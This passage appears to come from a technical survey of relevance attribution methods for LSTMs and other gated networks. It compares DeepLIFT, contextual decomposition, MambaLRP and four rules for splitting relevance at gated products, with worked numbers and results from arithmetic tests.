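Shrikumar and colleagues' 2017 method, DeepLIFT, handles the constant 0.5 by explaining the difference between the network's output for the actual input and its output for a reference input. The user chooses the reference to represent a neutral case. For handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used an all-black image, which matches the background. The network processes both inputs, so every unit has two values.

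At a weighted sum, the difference between the two pre-activations is the sum of the weighted differences of the inputs. The bias is the same in both runs and cancels out. At an activation function $f$, the Rescale rule divides the difference in output by the difference in pre-activation. If $a$ and $a^0$ are the actual and reference pre-activations, and $x_i$ and $x_i^0$ are the two values of input $i$ with weight $w_i$, then that input contributes

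$$
C_i = \frac{f(a) - f(a^0)}{a - a^0}\; w_i\,(x_i - x_i^0)
$$

to the unit's output. The fraction is a multiplier, and it plays the part that the derivative plays in an ordinary gradient calculation. DeepLIFT multiplies these factors along each path back to the inputs and adds up the paths.

The multiplier is the average slope of $f$ between the actual and reference pre-activations, so it cannot exceed the function's steepest slope, which is 1 for tanh and 0.25 for the sigmoid. When the two pre-activations almost coincide, DeepLIFT uses the derivative instead to avoid dividing by a tiny number. With a reference pre-activation of zero, DeepLIFT assigns 0.500 and −0.495 to the gate's terms of 2 and −1.98. These add up to 0.005, the amount by which the gate exceeds 0.5. In the nearly closed gate, the terms of −2 and −1 receive −0.302 and −0.151, which are correctly negative because these terms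 closed the gate.

For a tanh, Rescale often gives the same result as the simple LRP rule. According to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), Ancona and colleagues showed in 2018 that the two match when Rescale uses an all-zero reference and the activation function is 0 at 0. The biases must also be zero, since they would otherwise shift the reference pre-activations. The same passage includes gradient times input in the equivalence, but a tanh with a pre-activation of 3 is a counterexample. Arras and colleagues restrict the equivalence with gradient times input to networks whose only nonlinearities are max pooling and ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero.

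DeepLIFT's contributions add up to the difference between the actual score and the reference score. If these are 2.0 and 0.3, the method divides up 1.7 and leaves 0.3 unexplained. The biases receive no contribution, although they affect the reference score. The calculation needs two forward passes, one for each input, and one backward pass. Sequences of the same length can share one reference run.

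The choice of reference remains arbitrary, and it is harder for text than for images. Poerner and colleagues used word vectors of zeros, but an LSTM's memory can still move away from zero because the candidate's bias can add content at each step. Integrated gradients needs a similar baseline. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, chose sequences of full stops only after long experimentation and advice from the method's creators.

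Rescale also limits how much a gate can pass on. A gate with a reference value of 0.5 has at most 0.5 to divide among its inputs, however large its pre-activation becomes. Shrikumar and colleagues describe this effect for a sigmoid at the output of a network. If one input contributes 50 to the pre-activation and another contributes nothing, their scores are 0.5 and 0. If each contributes 100, each scores 0.25, so the first input's score halves even though its contribution has doubled. They recommend explaining the output unit's pre-activation instead. This doesn't help inside an LSTM, because the signal is multiplied by the gate's value, not its pre-activation.

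They expected DeepLIFT to be useful for recurrent networks because of saturation, but left open how to apply it to them. Poerner and colleagues took over the signal-take-all approach and treated the gates as weights. A reference run complicates this, since the gate has a reference value too. If $\bar q$ and $\bar s$ are the reference values of gate and signal, the product changes by

$$
q s - \bar q\,\bar s = q\,(s - \bar s) + (q - \bar q)\,\bar s .
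$$

Giving the whole difference to the signal is exact only if the second term is zero, for example because the reference signal is zero. In practice, the choice between LRP and DeepLIFT seems to matter little once the gates receive no relevance. Their scores on LSTMs differed by at most about four percentage points in these tests.

Shrikumar and colleagues also proposed RevealCancel, a rule for cases where positive and negative terms offset each other. It groups the terms by sign, measures each group's effect once on its own and once with the other group already present, and averages the two results. For the gate with terms of 2 and −1.98, RevealCancel assigns them 0.382 and −0.377. Poerner and colleagues tested only Rescale, so their results do not show how RevealCancel performs on an LSTM.

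### Contextual decomposition: averaging over orderings

Murdoch and colleagues applied a similar average to every term of a pre-activation. Their method, contextual decomposition, works forwards through the LSTM. The user selects a word or phrase, and the method splits each hidden state and cell state into two parts:

$$
h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c .
$$

The $\beta$ parts come from the selected phrase alone, and the $\gamma$ parts include everything that involves other words. To continue the split through a tanh or sigmoid, the method has to write the function's output as a sum with one share per term. It adds the terms one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over all possible orders. With two terms, the share of the first is

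$$
L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big].
$$

This is the Shapley value from game theory, which sets each member's share of a group's earnings to the average amount that member adds over all orders of joining. For the candidate with terms of 2 and 1, adding the larger term first raises the output by 0.964, and the smaller term then adds 0.031. In the opposite order, the smaller term adds 0.762 and the larger one adds 0.233. The average is 0.599 for the larger term and 0.396 for the smaller one.

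The table compares the methods on this candidate and on the gate with terms of 2 and −1.98. It uses a reference pre-activation of zero for Rescale.

| Method | Tanh, terms 2 and 1 | Sum | Sigmoid, terms 2 and −1.98 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, relevance equal to the unit's value | 0.663 and 0.332 | 0.995 | 50.5 and −50.0 | 0.505 |
| Gradient times input | 0.020 and 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.500 and −0.495 | 0.005 |
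| Rescale | 0.663 and 0.332 | 0.995 | 0.500 and −0.495 | 0.005 |
| Average over orderings | 0.599 and 0.396 | 0.995 | 0.382 and −0.377 | 0.005 |

For the sigmoid, the averages add up to $\sigma(a) - 0.5$, which leaves 0.5 to assign. Murdoch and colleagues write the gate as a sum of the shares of the word, the previous hidden state and the bias, but do not state which share includes the 0.5. The bias is the natural candidate, since it is the only one of the three that does not depend on the input.

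They also found that results improved when they always added the bias first. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, object that this tends to inflate the bias's share and makes it independent of the size of the other terms. Suppose a word and a bias each contribute 2 to a gate. If the bias comes first, the word gets σ(4) − σ(2) = 0.101. Averaging over both orders gives it 0.241. Jumelet and colleagues noticed the effect only after peer review and recalculated their results with all orderings, which changed the numbers but not their conclusions.

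#### Sorting the products

Once the gates and candidates are sums, the method can multiply out the gated products. For old memory, this gives

$$
f_t \odot c_{t-1} = \big[L_\sigma(W_f x_t) + L_\sigma(U_f \beta_{t-1}) + L_\sigma(U_f \gamma_{t-1}) + L_\sigma(b_f)\big] \odot \big(\beta_{t-1}^c + \gamma_{t-1}^c\big).
$$

Each resulting term is the product of one influence on the gate and one part of the memory. Murdoch and colleagues assign a term to the phrase if one factor comes from the phrase and the other comes from either the phrase or a bias. All other terms, including products of two biases, go to the rest of the input. They treat the output gate as a fixed multiplier because decomposing it did not improve their results.

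The sorting rule has a large effect on words that depend on later context. Suppose the first word of a text leaves a memory of 1.0, and the second word raises the forget gate from 0.5 to 0.9, so 0.9 of the memory remains. If we assign the constant 0.5 to the bias, contextual decomposition attributes only 0.5 to the first word, because the other 0.4 also involves the second word. When we run the method for the second word, that 0.4 again goes to the rest of the input because the memory came from the first word, so it is attributed to neither word. The signal-take-all rule would attribute the full 0.9 to the first word.

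Jumelet and colleagues generalised the method to let the user choose which terms count towards the phrase. They group the current word with either the phrase or the rest, which leaves 15 products from the forget and input gates. The original rule assigns five of them to the phrase. Jumelet and colleagues argue that this discards too much. In "The keys on the table are", the plural verb depends on "keys", but the words in between affect when the network uses that information. The revised rule therefore also counts content from the phrase when other words open the gate, following the reasoning that Arras and colleagues gave for LRP in 2017. It still excludes other words' content when the phrase opens the gate. In the example above, this change restores the first word's 0.9.

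They also tried sets of terms that isolate the role of the biases. One set always counts the word vectors as outside the phrase, to show how much of a prediction the network would make by default. Another leaves out every product that involves a bias. This flexibility is useful for testing hypotheses about a network, but it makes a phrase's score depend on the user's choice of set. Unlike Murdoch and colleagues, they also decompose the output gate.

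#### Conservation and cost

Within one run, the phrase's part and the remainder add up exactly to the score, apart from the output layer's bias. The scores of separate words may not add up to it, because each word has its own run and some interactions are not credited to any word, as the example shows. Arras and colleagues list contextual decomposition among the methods whose word relevances add up to the prediction, but in general only the two parts of a single run do.

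Contextual decomposition takes $T$ passes through the sequence to score $T$ words individually, so the computation grows with the square of the sequence's length. LRP scores all the words in two passes. However, LRP requires a separate backward pass for each output we want to explain, whereas a single run of contextual decomposition gives a phrase's contribution to every word in a language model's vocabulary.

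Arras and colleagues found that contextual decomposition did poorly on a subtraction task, and they suspect that saturated gates make the averaged shares inaccurate. The sorting rule is another possible cause. To subtract the second number from the first, the network must treat a number differently depending on what came before, and the original rule leaves such interactions out of both numbers' scores.

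### Holding part of a function constant

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, adapted LRP to Mamba, a newer type of sequence model that also uses gates. Mamba has an activation function called SiLU, which multiplies its input by a sigmoid of the same input, $y = x\,\sigma(x)$. They began with gradient times input and looked for the places where it fails to conserve relevance. For a SiLU unit whose output is the score, it gives

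$$
x\,\frac{dy}{dx} = x\,\sigma(x) + x^2\,\sigma'(x) = y + x^2\,\sigma'(x),
$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid. The last term is an error. At $x = 2$, the output is 1.76 but gradient times input gives 2.18, which is 24 percent too much. At $x = -1$, the output is −0.27 and the method gives only −0.07.

They solve this by treating the sigmoid factor as a constant during the backward pass. The function then becomes a multiplication by a fixed number, the error disappears, and relevance passes unchanged from $y$ to $x$. This matches LRP's existing treatment of tanh but is easier to program. In PyTorch, one command excludes the sigmoid from the gradient calculation, and ordinary gradient times input then produces the LRP result. The method again requires two passes.

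In tests on a language model and an image model, gradient times input severely violated conservation. MambaLRP, which also modifies other parts of the network, largely restored conservation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to biases, whose share of the relevance does not reach the inputs.

We can write any activation function in this form, as $a \cdot [f(a)/a]$ with the bracket held constant. As $a$ approaches zero, the bracket approaches 1 for tanh but grows without limit for a sigmoid, so applying the method to a sigmoid would bring back the inflated shares described above. SiLU contains a sigmoid but avoids this problem because its value at 0 is 0.

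The user still has to decide which factor to hold constant. For SiLU, conservation requires holding the sigmoid constant. At $x = 2$ this gives 1.76, the unit's output, whereas holding the factor $x$ constant and letting the sigmoid vary would give 0.42. Conservation does not determine how to divide relevance between two different units that are multiplied together. For Mamba's gated products, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues send half of the relevance to the gate. However, Mamba's gate is a SiLU unit, which outputs zero when its pre-activation is zero. An LSTM gate outputs 0.5 at that point, and this value would still need explaining, so the success of the equal split in Mamba is only limited evidence for using it in an LSTM.

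## Rules for dividing a gated product, and the arguments for them

Researchers have tried four rules for dividing the relevance $R_p$ of a product $p = q \cdot s$ between the gate $q$ and the signal $s$. All four conserve relevance, so conservation is no reason to prefer one over another. The main arguments instead use Taylor expansions, averages over the order in which the factors enter, and the behaviour of gradients at a product.

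### The four rules

Arras and colleagues introduced the signal-take-all rule in a 2017 paper, reasoning that a gate has already had its effect in the forward pass.

The proportional rule appeared in the same year. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied a Chinese-to-English translation model built from GRUs to measure how much each source word, and each word already translated, contributes to a hidden state. For element-by-element products, they give each factor a share of the relevance equal to that factor divided by the sum of the two factors. They give no reason for this choice. The formula resembles the epsilon rule, but it uses factors that the network multiplies instead of terms that it adds.

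The equal-split rule comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards that may arrive long after the actions that earned them. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2018) train an LSTM to predict the total reward, then trace the prediction back to individual actions. Their appendix lists three ways to divide a product of two positive factors, starting with the equal split. They give no argument for the equal split and prefer a rescaled version of the proportional rule.

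Arras and colleagues added the absolute-value rule in 2019 as a variant to test, which is the proportional rule with the sign of each factor removed.

The table gives the formulas and an example in which the gate is 0.5, the signal is −0.4 and the relevance equals their product, −0.2.

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Gate, example | Signal, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | $0$ | $R_p$ | 0 | −0.20 |
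| Proportional | $\dfrac{q}{q+s}\,R_p$ | $\dfrac{s}{q+s}\,R_p$ | −1.00 | 0.80 |
| Absolute-value | $\dfrac{\lvert q\rvert}{\lvert q\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}\,R_p$ | $\dfrac{\lvert s\rvert}{\lvert q\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}\,R_p$ | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Equal-split | $\tfrac12 R_p$ | $\tfrac12 R_p$ | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Only signal-take-all requires the user to know which factor is the gate. The other three rules treat the factors alike, which makes them easier to automate.

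### Problems with proportional shares

In the example, the signal makes the product negative, yet the proportional rule gives it a relevance of +0.80. This happens whenever a negative signal is smaller in magnitude than its gate. If the signal is −0.49 instead of −0.4, the factors sum to 0.01, and the rule divides a relevance of −0.245 into −12.25 for the gate and about 12.0 for the signal.

A stabiliser makes the shares smaller. With the value of 0.2 that Arras and colleagues needed in practice, the shares in this example are −0.58 and 0.57. Each is still more than twice the size of the product's relevance, and the stabiliser absorbs 95 percent of the total relevance. The absolute-value rule avoids the problem because the terms in its denominator cannot cancel each other.

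A second problem, which neither rule solves, is that the gate and the signal are on different scales. With a forget gate of 0.8, a memory of 4 receives 83 percent of the product's relevance and a memory of 0.2 receives 20 percent, although the gate lets through 80 percent of the memory in both cases.

Under the proportional rule, the shares can change even when the network's behaviour does not. Some versions of the LSTM, including those in *RUDDER*, multiply the tanh of the cell state by a constant such as 4. If we do this and divide all the weights applied to the hidden state by 4, each input gives the same output as before. But in the worked cell from the section on the backward pass, the output gate's proportional share falls from 42 percent to 15 percent. The shares under signal-take-all and the equal split do not change.

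Arjona-Medina and colleagues do offer a derivation of the proportional rule. They expand the product of two factors $x_1$ and $x_2$ around a point where both equal $a$:

$$
x_1 x_2 = a^2 + a(x_1 - a) + a(x_2 - a) + (x_1 - a)(x_2 - a).
$$

The two middle terms are the first-order contributions of the factors. As $a$ approaches zero, their ratio approaches $x_1$ to $x_2$, which is the proportional rule, but the terms also approach zero. For the worked cell's input gate of 0.731 and candidate of 0.834, with $a = 0.01$, they are about 0.007 and 0.008, while the product is 0.609. The derivation therefore divides only 2.5 percent of the product and applies the same ratio to the rest. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) list signal-take-all as the only one of the four rules that follows from a deep Taylor decomposition.

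The version that *RUDDER* prefers first rescales each factor to the range from 0 to 1, using its minimum and maximum, which removes the dependence on units. A third version takes logarithms so that a factor close to its maximum receives most of the relevance. Both versions assume positive factors. A tanh candidate ranges from −1 to 1, so a value of −1 would count as the minimum and receive no relevance, although it supplies the strongest possible negative content. *RUDDER* avoids this case because the candidates in its LSTMs for LRP are always positive.

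### The Taylor argument for signal-take-all

Deep Taylor decomposition is a framework for deriving LRP rules. It treats a unit's relevance as a function of the values below it, chooses a root point where that function is zero, and expands the function around that point. The first-order terms determine how much relevance each lower unit receives.

In their 2019 chapter, Arras and colleagues apply this to a gated product. Let $a_q$ and $a_s$ be the pre-activations of gate and signal. They model the relevance of the product as

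$$
\hat R_p(a_q, a_s) = \sigma(a_q)\,\tanh(a_s)\,k,
$$

where the constant $k$ makes the model match the actual relevance at the observed point. A sigmoid is never zero, so the model is zero only when $a_s = 0$. The nearest root to the observed point is therefore $(a_q, 0)$, which leaves the gate unchanged and sets the signal to zero. At a general root $(\tilde a_q, 0)$, the first-order terms are

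$$
\begin{aligned}
R_q &= \sigma'(\tilde a_q)\,\tanh(0)\,k\,(a_q - \tilde a_q) = 0, \\
R_s &= \sigma(\tilde a_q)\,\tanh'(0)\,k\,a_s = \sigma(\tilde a_q)\,k\,a_s .
\end{aligned}
$$

The gate's term is zero because tanh(0) is zero. If the signal's activation function doesn't saturate, as with the identity function or ReLU, and we use the nearest root, the signal's term equals the whole relevance, so the decomposition is exact.

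#### Where the argument is approximate

When the signal passes through a tanh, its term in the expansion contains $a_s$, whereas the model uses $\tanh(a_s)$. For the worked cell's candidate, $a_s$ is 1.2 and $\tanh(a_s)$ is 0.834, so the expansion assigns the signal 44 percent too much relevance. At a pre-activation of 3, it assigns about three times the right amount. The rule corrects this by giving the signal exactly $R_p$, which follows from conservation, not from the expansion. The forget gate does not have this problem because $c_{t-1}$ enters its product without passing through a tanh.

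The factor $k$ is not constant either. For new content in the worked cell, $k$ is the relevance per unit of cell state, which is 0.41. At the root, the candidate is zero, so the cell state contains only old memory. If we recompute the score there with the gates held fixed, $k$ rises to 0.54. Together, the two errors give new content a first-order term of 0.471, while its actual relevance is 0.250.

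These errors can change the size of the signal's term, but the gate's term is still zero. When the signal is zero, the product is zero whatever the gate's value, so a small change in the gate does not change the relevance. This holds even if $k$ varies, as long as it stays finite.

#### How much the choice of root matters

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of the Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the framework depends too heavily on the choice of root. The method is equivalent to gradient times input if the root stays fixed when the input changes slightly, but the theory can justify any explanation if the root can move with the input.

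The root $(a_q, 0)$ does move with the input, since $a_q$ depends on the current word and the previous hidden state. But the criticism has less force for a single gated product than in general, because every available root assigns the gate zero relevance. The choice of root affects only the signal's term. For a signal without a tanh and an input gate of 0.731, the nearest root assigns the signal $0.731\,s\,k$, the full relevance. A root with the gate at its neutral value of 0.5 assigns it only $0.5\,s\,k$. The remaining $0.231\,s\,k$ is in the second-order term, which depends on gate and signal together.

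The Taylor argument for signal-take-all depends on using the gate's actual value as its reference. With any other reference for the gate, part of the product is a joint effect that first-order terms cannot assign to either factor. An expansion around a signal of zero measures the gate's effect only where there is no signal to scale.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes AttnLRP, a 2024 method for transformers, as using deep Taylor decomposition to support a different rule, which splits relevance between both factors of a product. Arras and colleagues themselves note that a product of two sigmoids needs a different rule. Neither sigmoid can be zero, so the model has no root.

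### Arguments for an equal split

#### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the previous section introduced for the terms of a pre-activation, can also divide a product. If the gate and signal both start at zero and switch to their actual values one at a time, the first switch leaves the product at zero and the second adds all of $qs$. Each factor comes second in one of the two possible orders, so on average each adds half.

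This argument treats the two factors symmetrically and does not depend on their units. Its weak point in an LSTM is the baseline of zero, which represents a closed gate, because a gate without a bias is half open when its inputs contribute nothing.

#### AttnLRP

Transformers contain similar products: an attention layer multiplies information from each position in a text by an attention weight, which the network computes from that text. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats these weights as constants during the backward pass, which is the counterpart of signal-take-all. As a result, the query, the part of the input that determines where the network attends, receives no relevance through the attention layer.

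AttnLRP instead gives half of the relevance to the attention weights, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. It then uses gradient times input to pass that half back through the softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights. This step does not conserve relevance. The 2025 paper's justification is that a softmax can have a non-zero output when all its inputs are zero, and we can regard that output as a kind of bias.

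The sigmoid gate has the same property, with an output of 0.5 at zero. A comparable treatment of an LSTM would give the gate half of the relevance and pass that half back through the sigmoid using gradient times input. A term $w_i x_i$ in the gate's pre-activation would receive $(1-q)\,w_i x_i$ times the gate's relevance. This avoids the very large shares that arise when a gate's terms cancel, but some of the relevance never reaches the inputs. AttnLRP's success with equal splits therefore does not directly support the LSTM version, in which the epsilon rule distributes all of the gate's half among its inputs.

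#### Gradients that count a product twice

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues reached the equal split from gradient times input. In Mamba, both factors of the gated product depend on the layer's input $x$. After their method replaces the nonlinear parts with local linear versions, each factor is proportional to $x$, so the product is proportional to $x^2$. For example, if $z_A = 2x$ and $z_B = 0.5x$, the product is $y = x^2$. Gradient times input gives $x \cdot 2x = 2y$, which is twice the correct total.

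They correct this by holding half of the product constant:

$$
y = \tfrac12\,(z_A z_B) + \tfrac12\,[z_A z_B]_{\text{const}} .
$$

The equal split gives each factor in the gated product half of the relevance, which restores conservation. The paper acknowledges that holding one factor constant would also restore it, but chooses the equal split because it stays closer to the direction of the gradient. The equal split also did better in the paper's tests than holding the gate constant.

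The double counting does not carry over to an LSTM gate. Suppose the signal is linear and the gate is a sigmoid without a bias. Gradient times input then gives a total of

$$
q s + a_q\,\sigma'(a_q)\,s = q s\,\big[1 + a_q(1 - q)\big].
$$

The bracket never exceeds 1.28, but it would have to equal 2 for the product to count twice. It is 1.27 for the worked cell's input gate and −1.86 for a nearly closed gate with a pre-activation of −3, where the total has the wrong sign. Halving the gradient's result would therefore not restore conservation here. An equal split in an LSTM can still conserve relevance, but it needs a different justification.

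The design of Mamba suggests another reason for caution, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues combine the two rules to explain it. Mamba's memory follows the equation $h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t$, in which $\bar A_t$ and $\bar B_t$ depend on the input and act much like an LSTM's forget and input gates. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hold both constant, so all the relevance goes to the memory and the new content, which is the counterpart of signal-take-all. They use the equal split only for a separate gate that multiplies the memory's output.

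### Choosing a baseline for the gate

The Taylor and Shapley arguments rest on different assumptions about the gate's reference value. To show this, we can repeat the Shapley calculation with a baseline of zero for the signal and an arbitrary baseline $q_0$ for the gate. We derive the result here; it is not a rule taken from the literature.

If the signal changes first, it raises the product from 0 to $q_0 s$, and the gate then adds $(q - q_0)s$. If the gate changes first, it adds nothing because the signal is still zero, and the signal then adds $qs$. Averaging over the two orders gives

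$$
\text{signal: } \frac{s\,(q + q_0)}{2}, \qquad \text{gate: } \frac{s\,(q - q_0)}{2}.
$$

The two shares add up to $qs$. They are equal when $q_0 = 0$, and the signal receives everything when $q_0 = q$. Choosing between these two rules therefore means choosing what to compare the gate's value with. The equal split explains why the gate was not closed, while signal-take-all takes the gate's value as given and explains only the content that passed through it.

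A middle option is to set $q_0 = 0.5$, or $\sigma(b)$ for a gate with bias $b$. This is the gate's value when its inputs contribute nothing, so the gate receives relevance only for how far its inputs moved it. This solves both problems with sigmoids described in the previous section. If the inputs lowered the gate, its share has the opposite sign to the product's. If large terms in the pre-activation nearly cancel, the gate is close to its baseline and has little relevance to distribute.

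The disadvantage appears when a gate is nearly closed. With $q = 0.047$ and $q_0 = 0.5$, the signal receives $0.27s$ and the gate $-0.23s$, although the product is only $0.047s$. The signal gets credit for content that mostly never passed through, and the inputs that closed the gate receive a similar amount with the opposite sign. This may be a sensible way to explain how the gate blocked the content, but it explains less directly what produced the score.

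#### What the baseline does to long memories

The forget gate applies at every step, so a rule's effect compounds. On the direct route through the cell state, each step back multiplies the relevance per unit of memory by $(f + q_0)/2$. Signal-take-all sets $q_0 = f$, so the factor at each step is $f$, and over several steps this gives the product of forget gates derived earlier. The table shows how much remains after 10 steps when the forget gate is always 0.99.

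| Baseline $q_0$ | Factor per step | Remaining after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (signal-take-all) | 0.99 | 90% |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.745 | 5.3% |
| 0 (equal split) | 0.495 | 0.09% |

Under the equal split, a memory that the cell has kept almost intact loses half of its direct relevance at each step. The other half goes to the forget gate's inputs at that step, including words whose only effect was to leave the memory unchanged. Some of it can return to earlier words through the previous hidden state, but it then depends on the gate's weights and not on what the cell stored.

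This is a strong argument against the equal split at the forget gate, but it does not apply to a gate outside the memory, such as the one in Mamba. It also counts against a baseline of 0.5 for forget gates that are normally open. A gate with a bias of 3 is at 0.95 when its inputs contribute nothing, so the baseline $\sigma(b)$ gives a result much closer to signal-take-all.

Signal-take-all has the opposite weakness. A word may contribute nothing to the candidate but open the input gate, which lets content from the previous hidden state into memory. The word then receives no relevance at that step, although the content would not have entered without it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that using gates without giving them relevance may lead to inconsistencies.

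### The rules applied to the worked cell

The table shows how each method divides the worked cell's score of 0.539 among the current input, the previous hidden state and the previous cell state. The proportional and absolute-value rules agree here because all the signals are positive. The last row gives the drop in the score when we set each item to zero and recompute everything.

| Method | $x_t$ | $h_{t-1}$ | $c_{t-1}$ | Total |
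|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0.208 | 0.042 | 0.289 | 0.539 |
| Proportional, absolute-value | 0.593 | −0.134 | 0.080 | 0.539 |
| Equal split | 0.658 | −0.192 | 0.072 | 0.539 |
| Equal split, with gradient times input at the sigmoids | 0.171 | −0.023 | 0.072 | 0.220 |
| Gate baseline of 0.5 | 0.310 | 0.025 | 0.204 | 0.539 |
| Gradient times input | 0.264 | −0.069 | 0.110 | 0.306 |
| Drop in score on removal | 0.309 | −0.035 | 0.200 | – |

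(The shares for gradient times input add up to 0.305 because of rounding.)

Signal-take-all makes the previous cell state the largest contributor. The equal split assigns only 13 percent of the score to the previous cell state and more than 100 percent to the current input. Gradient times input leaves 43 percent of the score unassigned, mainly because the tanh functions are partly saturated. The version modelled on AttnLRP leaves 59 percent unassigned, which we would have to regard as a bias.

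Under the equal split, the negative relevance of $h_{t-1}$ comes entirely from the output gate. That gate's pre-activation is 0.5, the sum of 1 from the current input and −0.5 from the previous hidden state. The epsilon rule therefore gives the input twice the gate's relevance and the hidden state the negative of that relevance. The equal split gives the output gate a relevance of 0.269, so the input receives 0.539 and the hidden state −0.269. The other gates and the candidate give the hidden state 0.078, bringing its total to −0.192. The proportional rule produces the same pattern, with an output gate relevance of 0.225.

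The minus sign reflects a real effect, since the previous hidden state partly closed the output gate and removing it raises the score by 0.035. By this measure, the equal split has the right sign but a magnitude more than five times too large, while signal-take-all has the wrong sign because it ignores the gate. A baseline of 0.5 closely matches the effects of removal for $x_t$ and $c_{t-1}$, but it also has the wrong sign for $h_{t-1}$. A single invented cell is not enough to determine which rule is best.

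The example shows how sensitive the equal split is to cancellation. If we change the output gate's weight on $h_{t-1}$ from −1 to −1.9, its pre-activation falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the score falls to 0.443. The equal split then assigns 4.53 to the input and −4.15 to the previous hidden state. Signal-take-all assigns the input 0.171, and a baseline of 0.5 assigns it 0.292. The large numbers come from combining an equal split with the epsilon rule at a sigmoid. If this combination did poorly in an experiment, that alone would not show that gates should receive no relevance.

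## Experiments where the right answer is known

When an explanation of a trained network looks wrong, either the method has failed or the network uses inputs that it shouldn't. To tell these apart, researchers have tested LRP on tasks where they know which inputs matter.

There are two ways to set up such a test. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, call a network a grey box if it was trained on data that leave little doubt about what it must rely on. They call it a glass box if a person set its weights by hand, so that its workings are fully known. The main grey-box test of LRP on LSTMs is an arithmetic task, and the main glass-box test uses four networks that Hao built in 2020.

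### Adding and subtracting two numbers

In 2019, Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers in a longer sequence. The input at each step has two entries, one for numbers that count towards the answer and one for numbers that don't. Exactly one entry is non-zero at each step, as in this five-step example:

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.8 & 0 & 0 & 0.6 \\ 0.7 & 0 & 0.9 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
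$$

The correct output is 1.4 for addition and 0.2 for subtraction. The task is based on an older one by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in which separate marker inputs indicate the two numbers. Arras and colleagues removed the markers because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should receive.

Each LSTM had a single memory cell and 17 trainable weights. The training sequences had 4 to 10 steps, and the 2,500 test sequences had 13 or 14. For addition, the numbers had absolute values between 0.5 and 1 and could be negative, while for subtraction they were all positive. Arras and colleagues kept 50 accurate networks for each task. About half of the addition training runs and a third of the subtraction runs reached the required accuracy.

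They used three measures:

- The correlation between each of the two numbers and its relevance should be 100 percent for addition. For subtraction it should be 100 percent for the first number and −100 percent for the second.
- The two relevant steps should hold 100 percent of the relevance, ignoring signs.
- The two relevances should add up to the network's output, so the mean squared difference between their sum and the output should be zero.

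The tables give averages over the 50 networks.

| Addition | Correlation, first number (%) | Correlation, second number (%) | Share on the two steps (%) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.95 | 0.000002 |
| Equal split | 29.0 | 51.5 | 54.1 | 1.1 |
| Proportional | 0.8 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 1.3 |
| Absolute-value | 7.0 | 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.3 |
| Gradient times input | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 0.0024 |
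| Occlusion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 0.0002 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.00004 |

| Subtraction | Correlation, first number (%) | Correlation, second number (%) | Share on the two steps (%) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 | 0.0008 |
| Equal split | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 | 0.05 |
| Proportional | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 | 0.04 |
| Absolute-value | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 | 0.04 |
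| Gradient times input | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 | 0.0006 |
| Occlusion | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 | 0.05 |
| Contextual decomposition | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 | 0.05 |

Only signal-take-all and gradient times input pass both tests. The other three LRP rules fail even on addition. A method that spread relevance evenly over all 13 or 14 steps would give the two relevant steps about 15 percent of it, which is the share the proportional and absolute-value rules give them on subtraction. A method that gave both numbers no relevance would have a squared error of about 1.17 for addition and 0.04 for subtraction, and the errors of the three rules are about the same or slightly larger.

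The equal split's results on addition fit the earlier argument about forget gates. If each step back halved a number's relevance, that relevance would depend on how far back the number is as well as on its value, because the positions of the two numbers vary. We calculate that the correlations would then be about 33 percent for the first number and 62 percent for the second. The measured values of 29 and 51 percent are fairly close, given how much the results varied between networks.

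Gradient times input has an advantage in this test. If an LSTM subtracts accurately, its output should have a slope close to 1 for the first number and −1 for the second, so multiplying each slope by its number gives the right answer. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the method performs on tasks where the output levels off as the inputs grow, which is where it has difficulty.

### Why subtraction is harder

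Addition does not depend on order, so a network can solve it by summing the relevant entries. Subtraction requires the LSTM to remember which number came first, and Arras and colleagues note that it has to use its gates to do so.

We can build a one-cell LSTM by hand to see how this might work. Its candidate is 0.01 times the relevant number, minus twice the previous hidden state, which is small enough that tanh barely changes it. A relevant number opens the input gate (weight 20) and an irrelevant number closes it (weight −20). Large biases keep the forget and output gates at 1, and the output is −100 times the hidden state.

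When 0.8 arrives, the memory becomes 0.008 and stays there while irrelevant numbers keep the input gate closed. The cell subtracts by reversing the sign of its memory when the second number, 0.6, arrives. The candidate is then 0.006 − 0.016 = −0.010, so the memory becomes −0.002 and the output is 0.2.

The table shows the relevance of each number when 0.6 comes last. For contextual decomposition, we assign the sigmoid's constant 0.5 to the bias.

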